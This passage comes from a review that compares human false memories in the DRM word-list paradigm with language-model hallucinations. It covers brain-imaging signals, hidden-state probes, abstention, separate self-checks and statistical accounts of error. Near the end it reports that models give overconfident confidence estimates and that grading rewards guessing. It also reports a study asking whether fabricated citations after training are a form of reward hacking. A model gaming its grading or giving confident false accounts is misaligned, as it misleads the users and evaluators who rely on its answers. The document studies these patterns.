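|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Active | Less active | About as active as when called old |
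| Late | Active | About as active | Less active |

Activity in the late areas matched the students' answers. The early areas responded to shapes the students had seen, even ones they failed to recognise. A follow-up with twelve other people also found this response to unrecognised shapes. Slotnick and Schacter concluded that the early signal is mostly unconscious memory. If the students could have used it, they should have rejected most of the related shapes.

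The signal probably also depends on showing people the same shape again. Earlier studies that had people learn pictures and then tested them with words did not find reactivation in the early visual areas. A witness who answers a spoken question about a traffic sign is also being tested with words on something they saw.

The evidence for sounds is mixed. In *False memories in forensic psychology*, Pérez-Mata and Diges (2024) describe an early scanning study that found more activity in a sound-processing area for words people had heard than for lures. A later study did not replicate this result. Pérez-Mata and Diges report that researchers now regard activity in this area as a reliable sign of true recognition, but *Evidence of memory from brain data* describes the overall support for sensory reactivation as mixed.

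### Brain patterns that predict which lures work

Chadwick, Anjum and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic representations in the temporal pole predict false memories*, asked whether the brain represents some lures more like their list words than it does other lures. They scanned 18 people reading the words from 40 four-word DRM lists and the 40 lures. Participants only had to decide whether each word was more related to "manmade" or "natural".

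An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. For each list, the researchers took the pattern of activity across nearby voxels for the four list words together, and correlated it with the pattern for the lure. They then compared these 40 overlap scores with published rates at which other people falsely recognised the lures. The left temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe, was the only place in the brain where they found more false recognition of lures with higher overlap.

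The correlation was 0.40, so overlap accounted for about 16% of the variation between lists. The same 18 people had taken a DRM test an average of 65 days before the scan, and each person's overlap scores matched their own confident errors better than they matched other people's.

This result concerns how the brain represents words, since participants weren't trying to remember a list in the scanner. The overlap may reflect shared meaning or association. Chadwick and colleagues adjusted for how common the words were and how similar they looked, but not for backward associative strength, and they had picked each lure's strongest associates where possible.

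Overlap in the temporal pole can't serve as a sign of error either, because it also predicted better memory for the real list words. But it does seem to reflect something that contributes to false memories. Pérez-Mata and Diges describe three studies in which a weak electric current over this part of the brain reduced false memories.

### Electrical activity and pooled scans

Electrodes on the scalp can track the brain's response to a word over milliseconds. Researchers usually examine three parts of this response. The first, at about 300 to 500 milliseconds, seems to reflect familiarity. The second, over the parietal lobe at about 500 to 800 milliseconds, is linked to recollecting details. The third, over the right frontal lobe, is linked to checking the memory afterwards.

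Cadavid and Beato (2016), in *Memory Distortion and Its Avoidance*, found similar patterns for true and false recognition in all three brain responses. The parietal response is the most informative. It appeared when people falsely recognised a lure but not when they correctly rejected one, so it tracked what people thought they remembered.

Other studies disagree about each of the three parts. In one that Pérez-Mata and Diges review, the parietal response was stronger for true than for false recognition, but only among people who did poorly on the test. For misinformation, one study found weaker responses to false details that people had accepted than to details they had really seen, but another found no significant difference. Differences in materials and methods probably explain some of the disagreement.

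The meta-analysis *Event-related fMRI studies of false memory* (2016) looked for brain areas where the results of different scanning studies agree. False retrieval consistently involved parts of the frontal lobe and the left parietal lobe. No analysis found a common area in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, a structure central to forming memories. This kind of meta-analysis identifies where activity tends to occur, but doesn't measure how well that activity separates true memories from false ones.

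Extra frontal activity is also not specific to false memories. Using near-infrared light, Toglia and colleagues found that activity at the front of the brain was higher for false memories than for true ones, but it was also higher when people deliberately lied about the lures. *Can fMRI discriminate between deception and false memory?* pooled 28 studies of false memory (484 people) and 49 studies of deception (991 people), and found that both kinds of task activated several frontal and parietal regions. This activity may reflect the effort of a difficult decision, and decisions about true memories can be difficult too.

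### From an average difference to a single memory

The averages in the study of shapes drew on about 60 correct recognitions and 52 false ones per student. Averaging reduces noise, so a small difference can be statistically clear but useless for judging whether a single memory is true.

Suppose a brain signal averages half a standard deviation higher for true memories than for false ones. With 50 memories of each kind, the two averages would differ by 2.5 standard errors, which most researchers would accept as a real difference. But the best cut-off would classify individual memories correctly only 60% of the time.

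If a witness reported 100 details and 10 were false, the test would flag 6 of the false details and 36 of the true ones, so only one flag in seven would be correct. It is hard to reduce the noise by repeating the test on the same detail, because repeated questions can change the answer.

Laboratory errors also differ from those that matter most in court. In some experiments, researchers have persuaded people that they remember an entire childhood event that never happened. Pérez-Mata and Diges know of no study that measured the brain activity behind such a memory.

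Researchers can learn more by training a computer to recognise patterns across many voxels than by taking a single average. In *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states*, Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010) did this with brain scans taken while people judged whether they had seen faces before. The program could tell whether people experienced a face as old or new, even when it had learned from other people's scans. But they found that its ability to tell which faces really were old was "severely limited" when people had experienced the faces in the same way. It also did poorly when the task tested memory only indirectly.

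*Shared neural codes of recognition memory* describes classifiers trained on scalp-electrode recordings to distinguish new objects that people falsely recognised from new objects that they correctly rejected. The same classifiers could also distinguish personally familiar faces from unfamiliar ones, so a false feeling of familiarity has something in common with a justified one.

The same study found a signal of real exposure. Classifiers trained to tell forgotten objects from new ones could also tell forgotten faces from new ones, though for a shorter period. Like the early visual signal, this suggests that the brain can register an earlier encounter even when the person answers "new".

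*Hippocampal activity predicts contextual misattribution of false memories* gives more encouraging results for free recall. Hippocampal activity just before people spoke differed between correct and false recalls, and the researchers could predict which context a word came from. That could help identify a real word recalled from the wrong list, but it is less clear that it would help with a lure like *sleep*, which may not have been on any list.

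### How a probe on hidden states works

As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. To train a probe, researchers collect many of the model's answers, mark each one right or wrong, and save a hidden state from each, often the one at the last token. A simple probe gives every number in the hidden state a weight and converts the total into a probability:

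P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and training gives w = (1.2, −0.8) and b = −0.5. For an answer with the hidden state (2, 1), the total is 2.4 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the probe gives a 75% probability that the answer is wrong. For an answer with the hidden state (0.5, 1.5), the total is −1.1 and the probability is 25%.

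Researchers then score the probe on new questions, usually by its AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

Several groups have used hidden states to detect hallucinations, and some took this as evidence that models represent whether their own answers are true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, question this interpretation. They rebuilt the main types of detector, including one, based on work by Orgad and colleagues, that uses the final token's hidden state, and tested them separately on two kinds of error.

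### Errors that draw on the name and errors that don't

Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 incomplete sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Llama completed 3,506 of them correctly.

To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the probabilities of its next token changed. If P is the set of probabilities before the change, Q is the set afterwards and M is their average, the measure is:

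JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

It is 0 if blocking the name makes no difference and about 0.69 if the two sets have nothing in common. For example, if blocking lowers the probability of one answer from 0.9 to 0.3, and we treat all other answers as one alternative, the result is 0.21.

Errors with a change larger than the average for correct answers counted as "associated hallucinations", and the rest as "unassociated". Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

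Associated hallucinations were more common for well-known people. They made up 1% of answers about the people with the fewest Wikipedia views and 14% of answers about those with the most. Unassociated hallucinations, which did not depend heavily on the name, fell from 94% to 34% of answers but were still most of the errors about famous people.

The label "associated" is somewhat stronger than the test supports. Blocking the name shows that the answer depends on the name, but not that training linked the person to that particular wrong answer. A model asked for the father of an unknown Anna Kowalski might answer "Jan Kowalski" just by copying the surname, and blocking the name would probably change that answer a lot. Copying is unlikely to explain all these errors, though, because the errors were rare for obscure people, and copying should work equally well for them.

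### How far do the errors overlap with correct answers?

Inside Llama, associated hallucinations looked much like correct answers. The name's hidden states were about equally strong for both, and similar amounts of information passed from the name to the last token. For unassociated errors, the name's hidden states were about 5% weaker in the middle layers, and less information reached the last token.

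Cheang and colleagues used a silhouette score to measure the overlap at the last token. The score is near 1 when two groups form separate clusters and near 0 when they overlap. It was 0.40 for correct answers and unassociated errors, but 0.002 for correct answers and associated hallucinations.

Some of this similarity comes from how the researchers defined the groups. They classed a hallucination as associated if it depended on the name at least as much as the average correct answer does, so attention to the name was bound to look similar in both groups. They acknowledge this, but note that disrupting the hidden states, which they had not used to sort the errors, also had similar effects on both.

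Overlapping clusters can still differ along a direction that a probe could find, so the researchers trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on 200 of each. The table shows the AUROC for Llama, along with results for three detectors that don't use internal activity.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
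| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| The person's popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The results for unassociated errors are the main support for hidden-state detectors. The AUROC for these errors was 0.93, which is high, and they made up 84% of Llama's errors. If one probe could keep its AUROC for each kind of error on the natural mix, its overall AUROC would still be about 0.89.

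The probability of the answer was no better than chance at telling associated hallucinations from correct answers. This supports the concern in the previous section that a strong association can make a wrong answer as probable as a right one. The last-token probe did better, but its score of 0.69 corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.7. At one cut-off, a detector caught 60% of these errors but also flagged 32% of the correct answers.

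An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*. The current subtitle says that internal states "mainly" reflect the recall of knowledge, which fits the results better because 0.69 is clearly above chance. That score still may not be evidence of a signal for truth. If the model makes more mistakes about spouses than about fathers, for example, a probe could score above 0.5 just by recognising the type of question.

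### Does a detector work on errors it has not learned?

The probe's training and test questions used the same four templates, so its score of 0.93 doesn't show that it would work on questions about medicine or law. Cheang and colleagues also note that they tested only short factual completions, not long answers or models that reason at length.

Researchers tested whether learning about one kind of error helps with the other. They fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions where it had made one kind of error, while keeping its correct answers.

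| Errors used in training | Refused: unassociated | Refused: associated | Refused: answered correctly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |

After this training, the model refused questions that had led to associated hallucinations no more often than questions it had answered correctly. When it was trained on associated hallucinations themselves, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. The probes' AUROC on unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8 when their training examples included both kinds.

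A detector trained mostly on questions about obscure people may therefore work well on other obscure people and fail on famous ones. Like the features for unknown names in Gemma and Claude, such a detector mainly detects that the model has little information about the person. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe for the harder task of detecting confident errors, and it was only slightly better than existing methods.

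### Truth, or how the answer came to mind?

The signals found by the classifier in the study of faces and by the probes on Llama mostly reflect how an answer arose. The classifier could detect whether people felt they had seen a face before, but had great difficulty detecting whether they actually had when the feeling was the same. The probes could detect whether an answer drew on information about a person, but did much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when both drew on such information.

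People have some brain signals that depend on what happened. The students' early visual areas responded to shapes they had seen, whatever answer they gave. But this signal marks exposure, which establishes whether a memory is true only in experiments that ask whether an item appeared. A witness who saw a stop sign and then read about a yield sign has encountered both, so a signal that the yield sign is familiar would not show that it was at the junction. A trace of *seeing* the sign would be more useful, if researchers could detect it for a single memory.

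A model that answers from its weights has even less information for telling a true statement from a familiar one. Cheang and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama has a real connection with Chicago, and training text often mentions them together. A signal inside the model could correctly show that it is using this connection, and the answer would still be wrong. A model's closest equivalent to the early visual trace would be the exact text of a word list in its context.

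Failure to find a signal for truth is more informative in an open language model than in a brain. An fMRI scan measures blood oxygen over several seconds and combines the activity of a great many cells, so it could miss a signal that the brain contains. Researchers can read every number in an open model's hidden states, so a weak result from a probe is better evidence that no simple signal exists at the point the probe reads. A signal could still be spread over several layers or take a form that the probe can't learn.

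A stricter test for models would, like the study of faces, keep the retrieved answer the same. Researchers could collect pairs of sentences about the same person that a model completes with the same word, correctly in one and wrongly in the other, such as "Obama worked in Chicago" and "Obama was born in Chicago". They would train the probe on some relations, such as birthplaces and workplaces, and test it on others, so that it could not succeed just by recognising the type of question. If the probe still gave the false sentences higher scores, the model's hidden states would contain information about truth beyond the strength of the association.

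## What reduces false recall, and does it work on models?

Researchers can't reliably detect confident errors from brain activity or a model's hidden states, so it matters whether people and models can make fewer of them. Psychologists have tried several ways to reduce false memories of DRM lures, and each has a rough counterpart in how people use language models.

### Warning people about the trap

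Gallo, Roberts and Seamon (1997), in *Remembering words not presented in lists*, compared three groups on a recognition test. One group knew nothing about the illusion, another was told to minimize all false alarms, and the third learned about critical lures in advance. The forewarned group still accepted many lures, but fewer than either of the other groups, so knowing about the specific illusion helped more than general caution did.

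While hearing *bed*, *rest* and *tired*, someone who knows about the trap can work out that the missing word, or lure, is *sleep* and remember to reject it. Cadavid, Beato and colleagues call this strategy "identify-to-reject" in *Feelings of Contrast at Test Reduce False Memory in the Deese/Roediger-McDermott Paradigm*. It only works if people can guess the lure. *Effective Warnings in the Deese-Roediger-McDermott False-Memory Paradigm* reports that warnings can reduce false memories substantially when the lure is easy to identify.

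The strategy is also less useful if the theme word might be on the list. In McDermott and Roediger (1998), *Attempting to Avoid Illusory Memories*, half the lists included the theme word. The researchers explained the illusion, asked people to notice whether the theme word was present, and tested them on a single word straight after each list. The warning reduced false recognition, but people were still poor at telling whether they had heard the theme word.

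Warnings are less effective when given after the lists. Gallo, Roediger and McDermott (2001), in *Associative false recognition occurs without strategic criterion shifts*, found that a late warning reduced errors only when none of the lists had included its lure. People can then reject every word that sums up a list's theme without needing to remember whether it was on the list. When half the lists included their lures, the late warning had little effect.

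A warning can also make people recognize fewer of the words they studied. Heit, Brockdorff and Lamberts (2004), in *Strategic Processes in False Recognition Memory*, tested 40 students on lists that mixed words from eight themes in random order, which probably made the lures harder to guess. Students answered at a tone, which sounded between 200 and 1,100 milliseconds after each test word appeared. Warned students said "old" less often to lures, but also to unrelated words and to words they had studied. They were no better than unwarned students at telling studied words from lures, as measured by d′, so the warning had only made their criterion for saying "old" stricter.

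Extra time did help. Students could barely distinguish lures from studied words at the earliest tone, but they did better at later ones. More reasoning sometimes helps models in a similar way. In the scientist test, it removed about three-quarters of Claude's errors, though Gemini made slightly more errors with it.

### Telling a model to abstain when unsure

For a model, the equivalent of a general warning is a prompt to answer only if it knows the answer. Given such instructions, DeepSeek-V3 still invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, and GPT-5 still answered 49% of Artificial Analysis's questions wrongly. Neither test included the same questions without the instruction, so the instruction may have helped somewhat.

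Abstaining more also reduces the number of right answers, as it did for Qwen 3 in *Know2Guess*. Jung and Gonen found the same trade-off with invented concepts. Of their six main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B hallucinated least, at 7.3% and 9.1%, compared with 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. But models that abstained often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. A prompt warning that some concepts are fake would need testing on a mixture of real and invented concepts, for the same reason that McDermott and Roediger put the lure in half their lists.

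People are fairly good at withholding answers they doubt. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) describe a model in which people estimate how likely an answer is to be right and report it only if that estimate passes a threshold. In an earlier experiment with an incentive to be accurate, a quarter of participants made no errors.

Koriat and colleagues also reviewed 108 DRM studies in which people could choose what to report. On average, people recalled 50% of the list words and 34% of the lures. But 89% of the words they reported were correct, because each list has many words and only one lure.

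The average participant still reported 3.2 lures and 2.7 other wrong words. Lures made up 54% of these errors, even though each list has only one lure and a person could wrongly report thousands of other words. Some of this imbalance must arise because lures come to mind more often, but it also suggests that people's own screening lets many of them through.

Abstention has the same weakness in models. Simhi and colleagues found that withholding uncertain answers missed many confident errors on questions the models could answer. The parallel is real because people and models both decide what to withhold based on certainty, whether felt or scored. Abstention catches scattered errors much better than associative ones.

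### Expecting a real memory to have more detail

In *Pictorial encoding reduces false recognition of semantic associates*, Israel and Schacter (1997) gave people a better reason to reject a lure. In their second experiment, 36 students heard lists of twelve words. Half saw each word printed as they heard it, and the other half saw a line drawing of it. The table shows how often they called each type of word old.

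| Type of word | With printed words | With drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Studied | 79% | 78% |
| Critical lure | 66% | 35% |
| Lure for a list they had not studied | 28% | 8% |

The drawings nearly halved false recognition without reducing the hit rate. The d′ between studied words and lures, calculated from z scores as before, rose from about 0.4 to 1.2. But the drawings also helped people reject unrelated words. The gap between related and unrelated lures stayed at about 1.0, so the theme still made a lure seem more familiar than other new words.

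Schacter, Israel and Racine (1999), in *Suppressing False Recognition in Younger and Older Adults*, attribute the benefit to a "distinctiveness heuristic". People who have seen a drawing with every word expect to remember one, so if no drawing comes to mind, they conclude that the word is new. When they changed the study conditions so that this reasoning no longer worked, the benefit disappeared in both age groups.

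The heuristic may not be the only reason pictures reduce false memories. *Why distinctive information reduces false memories* (Gingerich and Dodson) reports evidence that pictures also make people take in less of what the words have in common. Huff and colleagues had people solve an anagram to produce each list word, which increased correct recognition and reduced false recognition equally for critical lures and other related words. Huff and colleagues estimate that the anagrams changed both what people stored and how carefully they checked it at the test.

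For a model, the nearest procedure is to ask whether something exists before asking about it. A model should have more information about a term that is real and well known. Jung and Gonen's results give a rough upper limit on the errors that would remain if a system stopped whenever the answer to the first question was no. GPT-OSS would explain at most about 2.4% of the invented terms instead of 41.0%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash would explain at most 6.3% instead of 41.6%.

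The reasoning is similar to the distinctiveness heuristic and has a similar limit: missing detail is a sign that something is new or invented only if the real thing would have left detail behind. A person who studied printed words can't expect to remember a drawing, and a model may have learned very little about an obscure but real disease. Since models treat rare concepts much like invented ones, the existence question would probably also block some right answers.

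This procedure doesn't help with most associative errors about real things. When a model wrongly chooses Frances Arnold over Jennifer Doudna, asking whether Arnold exists doesn't expose the error, because she is a real person. The human heuristic can catch associative errors because it depends on remembering details of the occasion. A student may know a great deal about sleep but not remember seeing a drawing of it.

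### Recalling a fact that rules out the answer

In recall-to-reject, as in the recollection rejection described earlier, people reject a false memory because they recall something incompatible with it. *Two types of recollection based monitoring in younger and older adults* gives the example of someone who remembers hearing an item and decides that they did not see it, since each item came in only one form.

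DRM lists give people little chance to use recall-to-reject, since a list could contain both *tired* and *sleep*. *Associative Recognition in Alzheimer's Disease* notes that the strategy may be of little use in the basic task, even for younger adults.

This approach is better suited to questions with only one right answer. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking which physicist did *not* formulate special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may choose Einstein because training associated him so strongly with relativity. But if asked separately whether Einstein formulated special relativity, the model could say yes, which rules him out.

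Their test results can be used to estimate how well this would work. Suppose a system asks the model about the decisive fact separately for each scientist, then names a scientist only if both answers point to the same one. The system names the right scientist if both answers are correct and the wrong one if both are wrong. If only one is correct, the answers conflict and the system abstains. The table compares this method with asking the model to choose directly on the 2,925 questions.

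| Model | Direct choice: right | Direct choice: wrong | Separate checks: right | Separate checks: abstains | Separate checks: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | about 2,230 | about 695 | 2,233 | 667 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 1,836 | 1,089 | 1,741 | 1,133 | 51 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | about 2,625 | about 300 | 2,546 | 362 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2,852 | 73 | 2,841 | 84 | 0 |

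The separate checks would remove at least about 95% of the wrong answers for every model in the table. DeepSeek would lose 95 right answers overall, and Claude would lose almost none. If the system used the model's direct choice whenever the checks conflicted, Claude would get 2,634 questions right and 291 wrong, which improves both numbers.

This estimate is probably too favourable for ordinary use, because the researchers had already identified the decisive fact and supplied both candidate answers. A model checking its own answer would have to generate the right alternative and identify which fact distinguishes the two.

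The same idea extends to checking a long answer by splitting it into claims and asking the model about each one in a new conversation. This can catch guesses that change between attempts, such as the invented birthdays. It can also catch an associative error if the model has the relevant fact but didn't use it. It is less likely to work when the association affects the fact itself. A model that gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago may well repeat the error when asked separately.

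Separate checks only superficially resemble McDermott and Roediger's test, which asked people about one word at a time, immediately after each list. People still did poorly. Isolating the question didn't help, because *sleep* felt familiar and there was no other fact to consult. The scientist questions come closer to recall-to-reject because the model can often give a fact that excludes the tempting answer.

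### Studying the list again or looking it up

Repetition strengthens the memory of the exact words. In *When True Memories Suppress False Memories*, Kensinger and Schacter (1999) played the same long list five times to younger adults (17 to 25) and older adults (60 to 75), and tested them after each playing. They tested recall in one experiment and recognition in another, with different people.

| | Younger, first test | Younger, fifth test | Older, first test | Older, fifth test |
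|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lures recalled | 38% | 14% | 38% | No significant change |
| Lures recognised | 89% | 44% | 80% | 76% |

Repetition did help the older adults recall and recognise more of the real words, and it reduced their false alarms to unrelated words as much as it did the younger group's. Kensinger and Schacter conclude that repetition strengthens memory for both the gist and the details of individual words, and that older adults rely more on the gist. Remembering the gist is enough for a person to reject an unrelated word, but it makes a lure seem more likely to have been on the list.

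The recognition results may exaggerate the age difference because the same lures appeared on all five tests. Older adults may have remembered a lure from an earlier test and attributed it to the list, a source-monitoring error. This can't fully explain the recall results, because participants in that experiment were never shown the lures, though they may have remembered writing them down.

Combining repetition with a warning works even better for young adults. In *Attempting to avoid false memories in the Deese/Roediger-McDermott paradigm*, Watson, McDermott and Balota (2004) gave people the same list of 60 words five times. Young adults who had a warning almost stopped recalling the lures by the second attempt. The warning also reduced older adults' errors on the first attempt, but they did not improve after that. Hearing the words more slowly also reduced their false recall.

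Repetition during training can also give a model a more exact record, as Orhan found when models saw sentences two or three times. Users can't retrain a model for every question, but they can add the source to the prompt. This provides a more complete record than repeated study does, because the model has the exact words available while it answers.

Looking things up also reduces associative errors. Nearly all the scientist errors disappeared when Hu and colleagues put both profiles in the prompt. The questions were the same, so the improvement was not limited to easy or scattered mistakes. It also did not require the models to abstain.

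This test supplied the profiles, but in practice a system first has to find the right text. Many systems search by similarity of meaning, and that kind of search accepted 58% of lures in the DRM test described earlier. It could return a page about a scientist with a similar career, and so reintroduce the associative error through the source. Searching for an exact name reduces this risk but can miss pages that use a different name or spelling.

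## Where does the comparison with human memory break down?

A person who falsely remembers that *sleep* was on a word list is wrong about the list, but not about sleep itself. A model that answers "Frances Arnold" instead of "Jennifer Doudna" gets a fact about the world wrong, and there was no particular occasion for it to remember. Both main theories of the DRM illusion explain mistakes about what was on a list, so they apply to most hallucinations only by analogy.

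### Are general-knowledge errors a better match?

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. They fail to use this fact because the question sounds right, much like a model that chooses the wrong scientist after answering correctly about each one separately. The human error doesn't involve remembering a particular occasion.

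*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses "semantic illusion", the psychologists' name for this error, for one kind of model error. The researchers repeat a question in up to 30 wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. If the model answers correctly under any of these conditions, the original error counts as a semantic illusion. If the model is always wrong and never expresses doubt, the error counts as a confabulation.

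However, the models' errors are only loosely comparable to people's errors on the Moses question. Gemma answered the typical semantic-illusion question correctly in only 17% of the wordings, and Llama in 13%. Anyone who knows the story of Noah would do much better over 30 attempts, so some of the models' right answers may have been lucky guesses.

People also produce plausible answers when they don't know the fact. For *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), people answered questions whose answers they did not know. One person, asked about the rules for a type of US retirement account, invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payments from age 65. These rules are false but use the right vocabulary, so people's guesses can also come close to the truth. However, these people knew they were making things up, so their answers resemble a model's guesses more than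 they resemble sincere false memories.

When a model answers a question from its weights, its errors are more like people's general-knowledge errors than their false memories. General-knowledge errors also include the confident, widely shared mistakes that Koriat studied, so the problem of confidence remains even with this comparison.

### Does stated confidence correspond to remembering?

When people say they "remember" a lure, they are reporting an experience, even if it is mistaken. A model's statement that it is 90% sure is text shaped by training, like the rest of its output. The stated confidence may still be informative, but it often doesn't behave like a stable degree of belief.

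*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports how confident models were in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315% when they presented the answers as the model's own, and from about 135% to 243% when they presented the same kind of answers as the user's.

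A language model's self-reported confidence also depends on how the request is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), researchers used equivalent prompts to ask about confidence in the same fixed answers. Between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8 just because the prompt changed.

However, models' stated confidence does carry some information. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that it averaged 0.913 for models' own right answers and 0.813 for their own wrong ones, but those averages come from different questions. On the questions a model got wrong, it was about as confident in its own wrong answer as in the right answer when the researchers supplied it.

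It is therefore fair to compare how well people's and models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. But a model's high confidence is not a fair equivalent of "I remember hearing it", because none of these measurements gives evidence of such an experience.

### How statistics alone could produce errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain hallucinations without using association or memory at all. Their argument begins with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this task if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. They set the cut-off at 1 divided by the number of plausible errors, assume that the training text contains no errors, and prove that:

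err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_judge is its error rate when judging an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration.

Birthdays show why this holds. If 20% of true birthday statements fall below the cut-off because the model hasn't learned them, a calibrated model also puts 20% of its probability on statements below the cut-off. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and each statement below the cut-off gets at most a tiny probability, so nearly all of that 20% goes to wrong dates. In the formula, the judge misses 20% of the valid half of the mix, so its error rate is at least 10%, and doubling that gives 20% again.

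Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how much a model has not learned. The chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the share of items seen exactly once so far. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further statements will be about people who weren't in the sample. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues note in OpenAI's original 2025 paper that the argument doesn't depend on a particular type of network.

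In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction with very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

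Hallucinations increase with the share of rare facts, as predicted, but only half as steeply as the birthday example suggests. The formula implies that the models became badly miscalibrated as that share grew, and Miao and Kearns did measure a rise in miscalibration. The 20% floor therefore applies only to a well-calibrated model. Miao and Kearns also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucinations by up to 40%, because it made the models overconfident about facts they had learned well.

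Hallucinations are avoidable under this account. According to OpenAI's paper, a system that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Other researchers have proved that every language model must fail on infinitely many inputs, but Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) show in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, those inputs can be so rare that they hardly matter.

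### What each explanation leaves out

The statistical account and the association account do best on different findings.

| Finding | Statistical account | Association account |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals are usually right and obscure birthdays often wrong | Predicts it | Predicts it only if obscure facts have stronger rivals |
| A model gives three different wrong birthdays for one person | Predicts it | Does not explain it |
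| A model keeps giving the same near neighbour of the right answer | Allows it | Predicts it |
| A model chooses the wrong scientist despite knowing both facts | Attributes it to a poor model | Predicts it |

The statistical account doesn't predict which wrong answer a model will give. In their theorem about facts seen once, Kalai and colleagues define an arbitrary fact as one whose right answer is drawn at random from all the possible ones, independently of every other fact, so nothing in the question favours one wrong answer over another. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for scientists with similar careers. *Innovation* (2026) describes another limit, in an earlier version of the result. If the training corpus is large enough, that version sets no minimum error rate unless one also assumes that the facts follow a certain regularity.

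Invented references are harder to explain. Kalai and colleagues expect few publications to appear only once in the training text, since authors, publishers and other papers all mention them, yet models often invent references. The researchers suggest that the network is a poor model of this kind of fact, and less reliable than a database of titles would be. This is probably true, but a network could be a poor model for many reasons, and interference between similar titles and authors could be one of them.

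Models also seem to share some of their confident errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that they sometimes chose the same wrong option with high confidence. The comparison was small, one of its results was not statistically significant, and the answer key may have been wrong for some questions. If the pattern is real, something common to the models' training must favour particular errors, and shared associations are one possible cause.

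Miao and Kearns' film models show how the two explanations can work together. Each model learned only which item follows which, so any two neighbouring items in a false record must have appeared together in the training data. A model might move from a director to a genre, and then to a year that belongs to a different film of that genre. The share of rare facts affects how often the model makes errors, and the learned links determine which errors it makes.

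### Does grading teach models to guess?

The formula applies to base models. Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants still hallucinate after further training because of how developers score them. On most tests, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

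If a wrong answer costs L points instead, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is greater than:

t = L / (1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that the model can decide whether to answer. If the penalty is 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Researchers tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. When the same answers were scored with one point off for each error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

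This shows that accuracy scores can discourage a useful method, but not that such scores caused the models to guess. Even when told about the penalty, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate incentive from inability as causes of fabricated citations. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open models at different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations made fabrication much more common in the further-trained models, but not in the base models.

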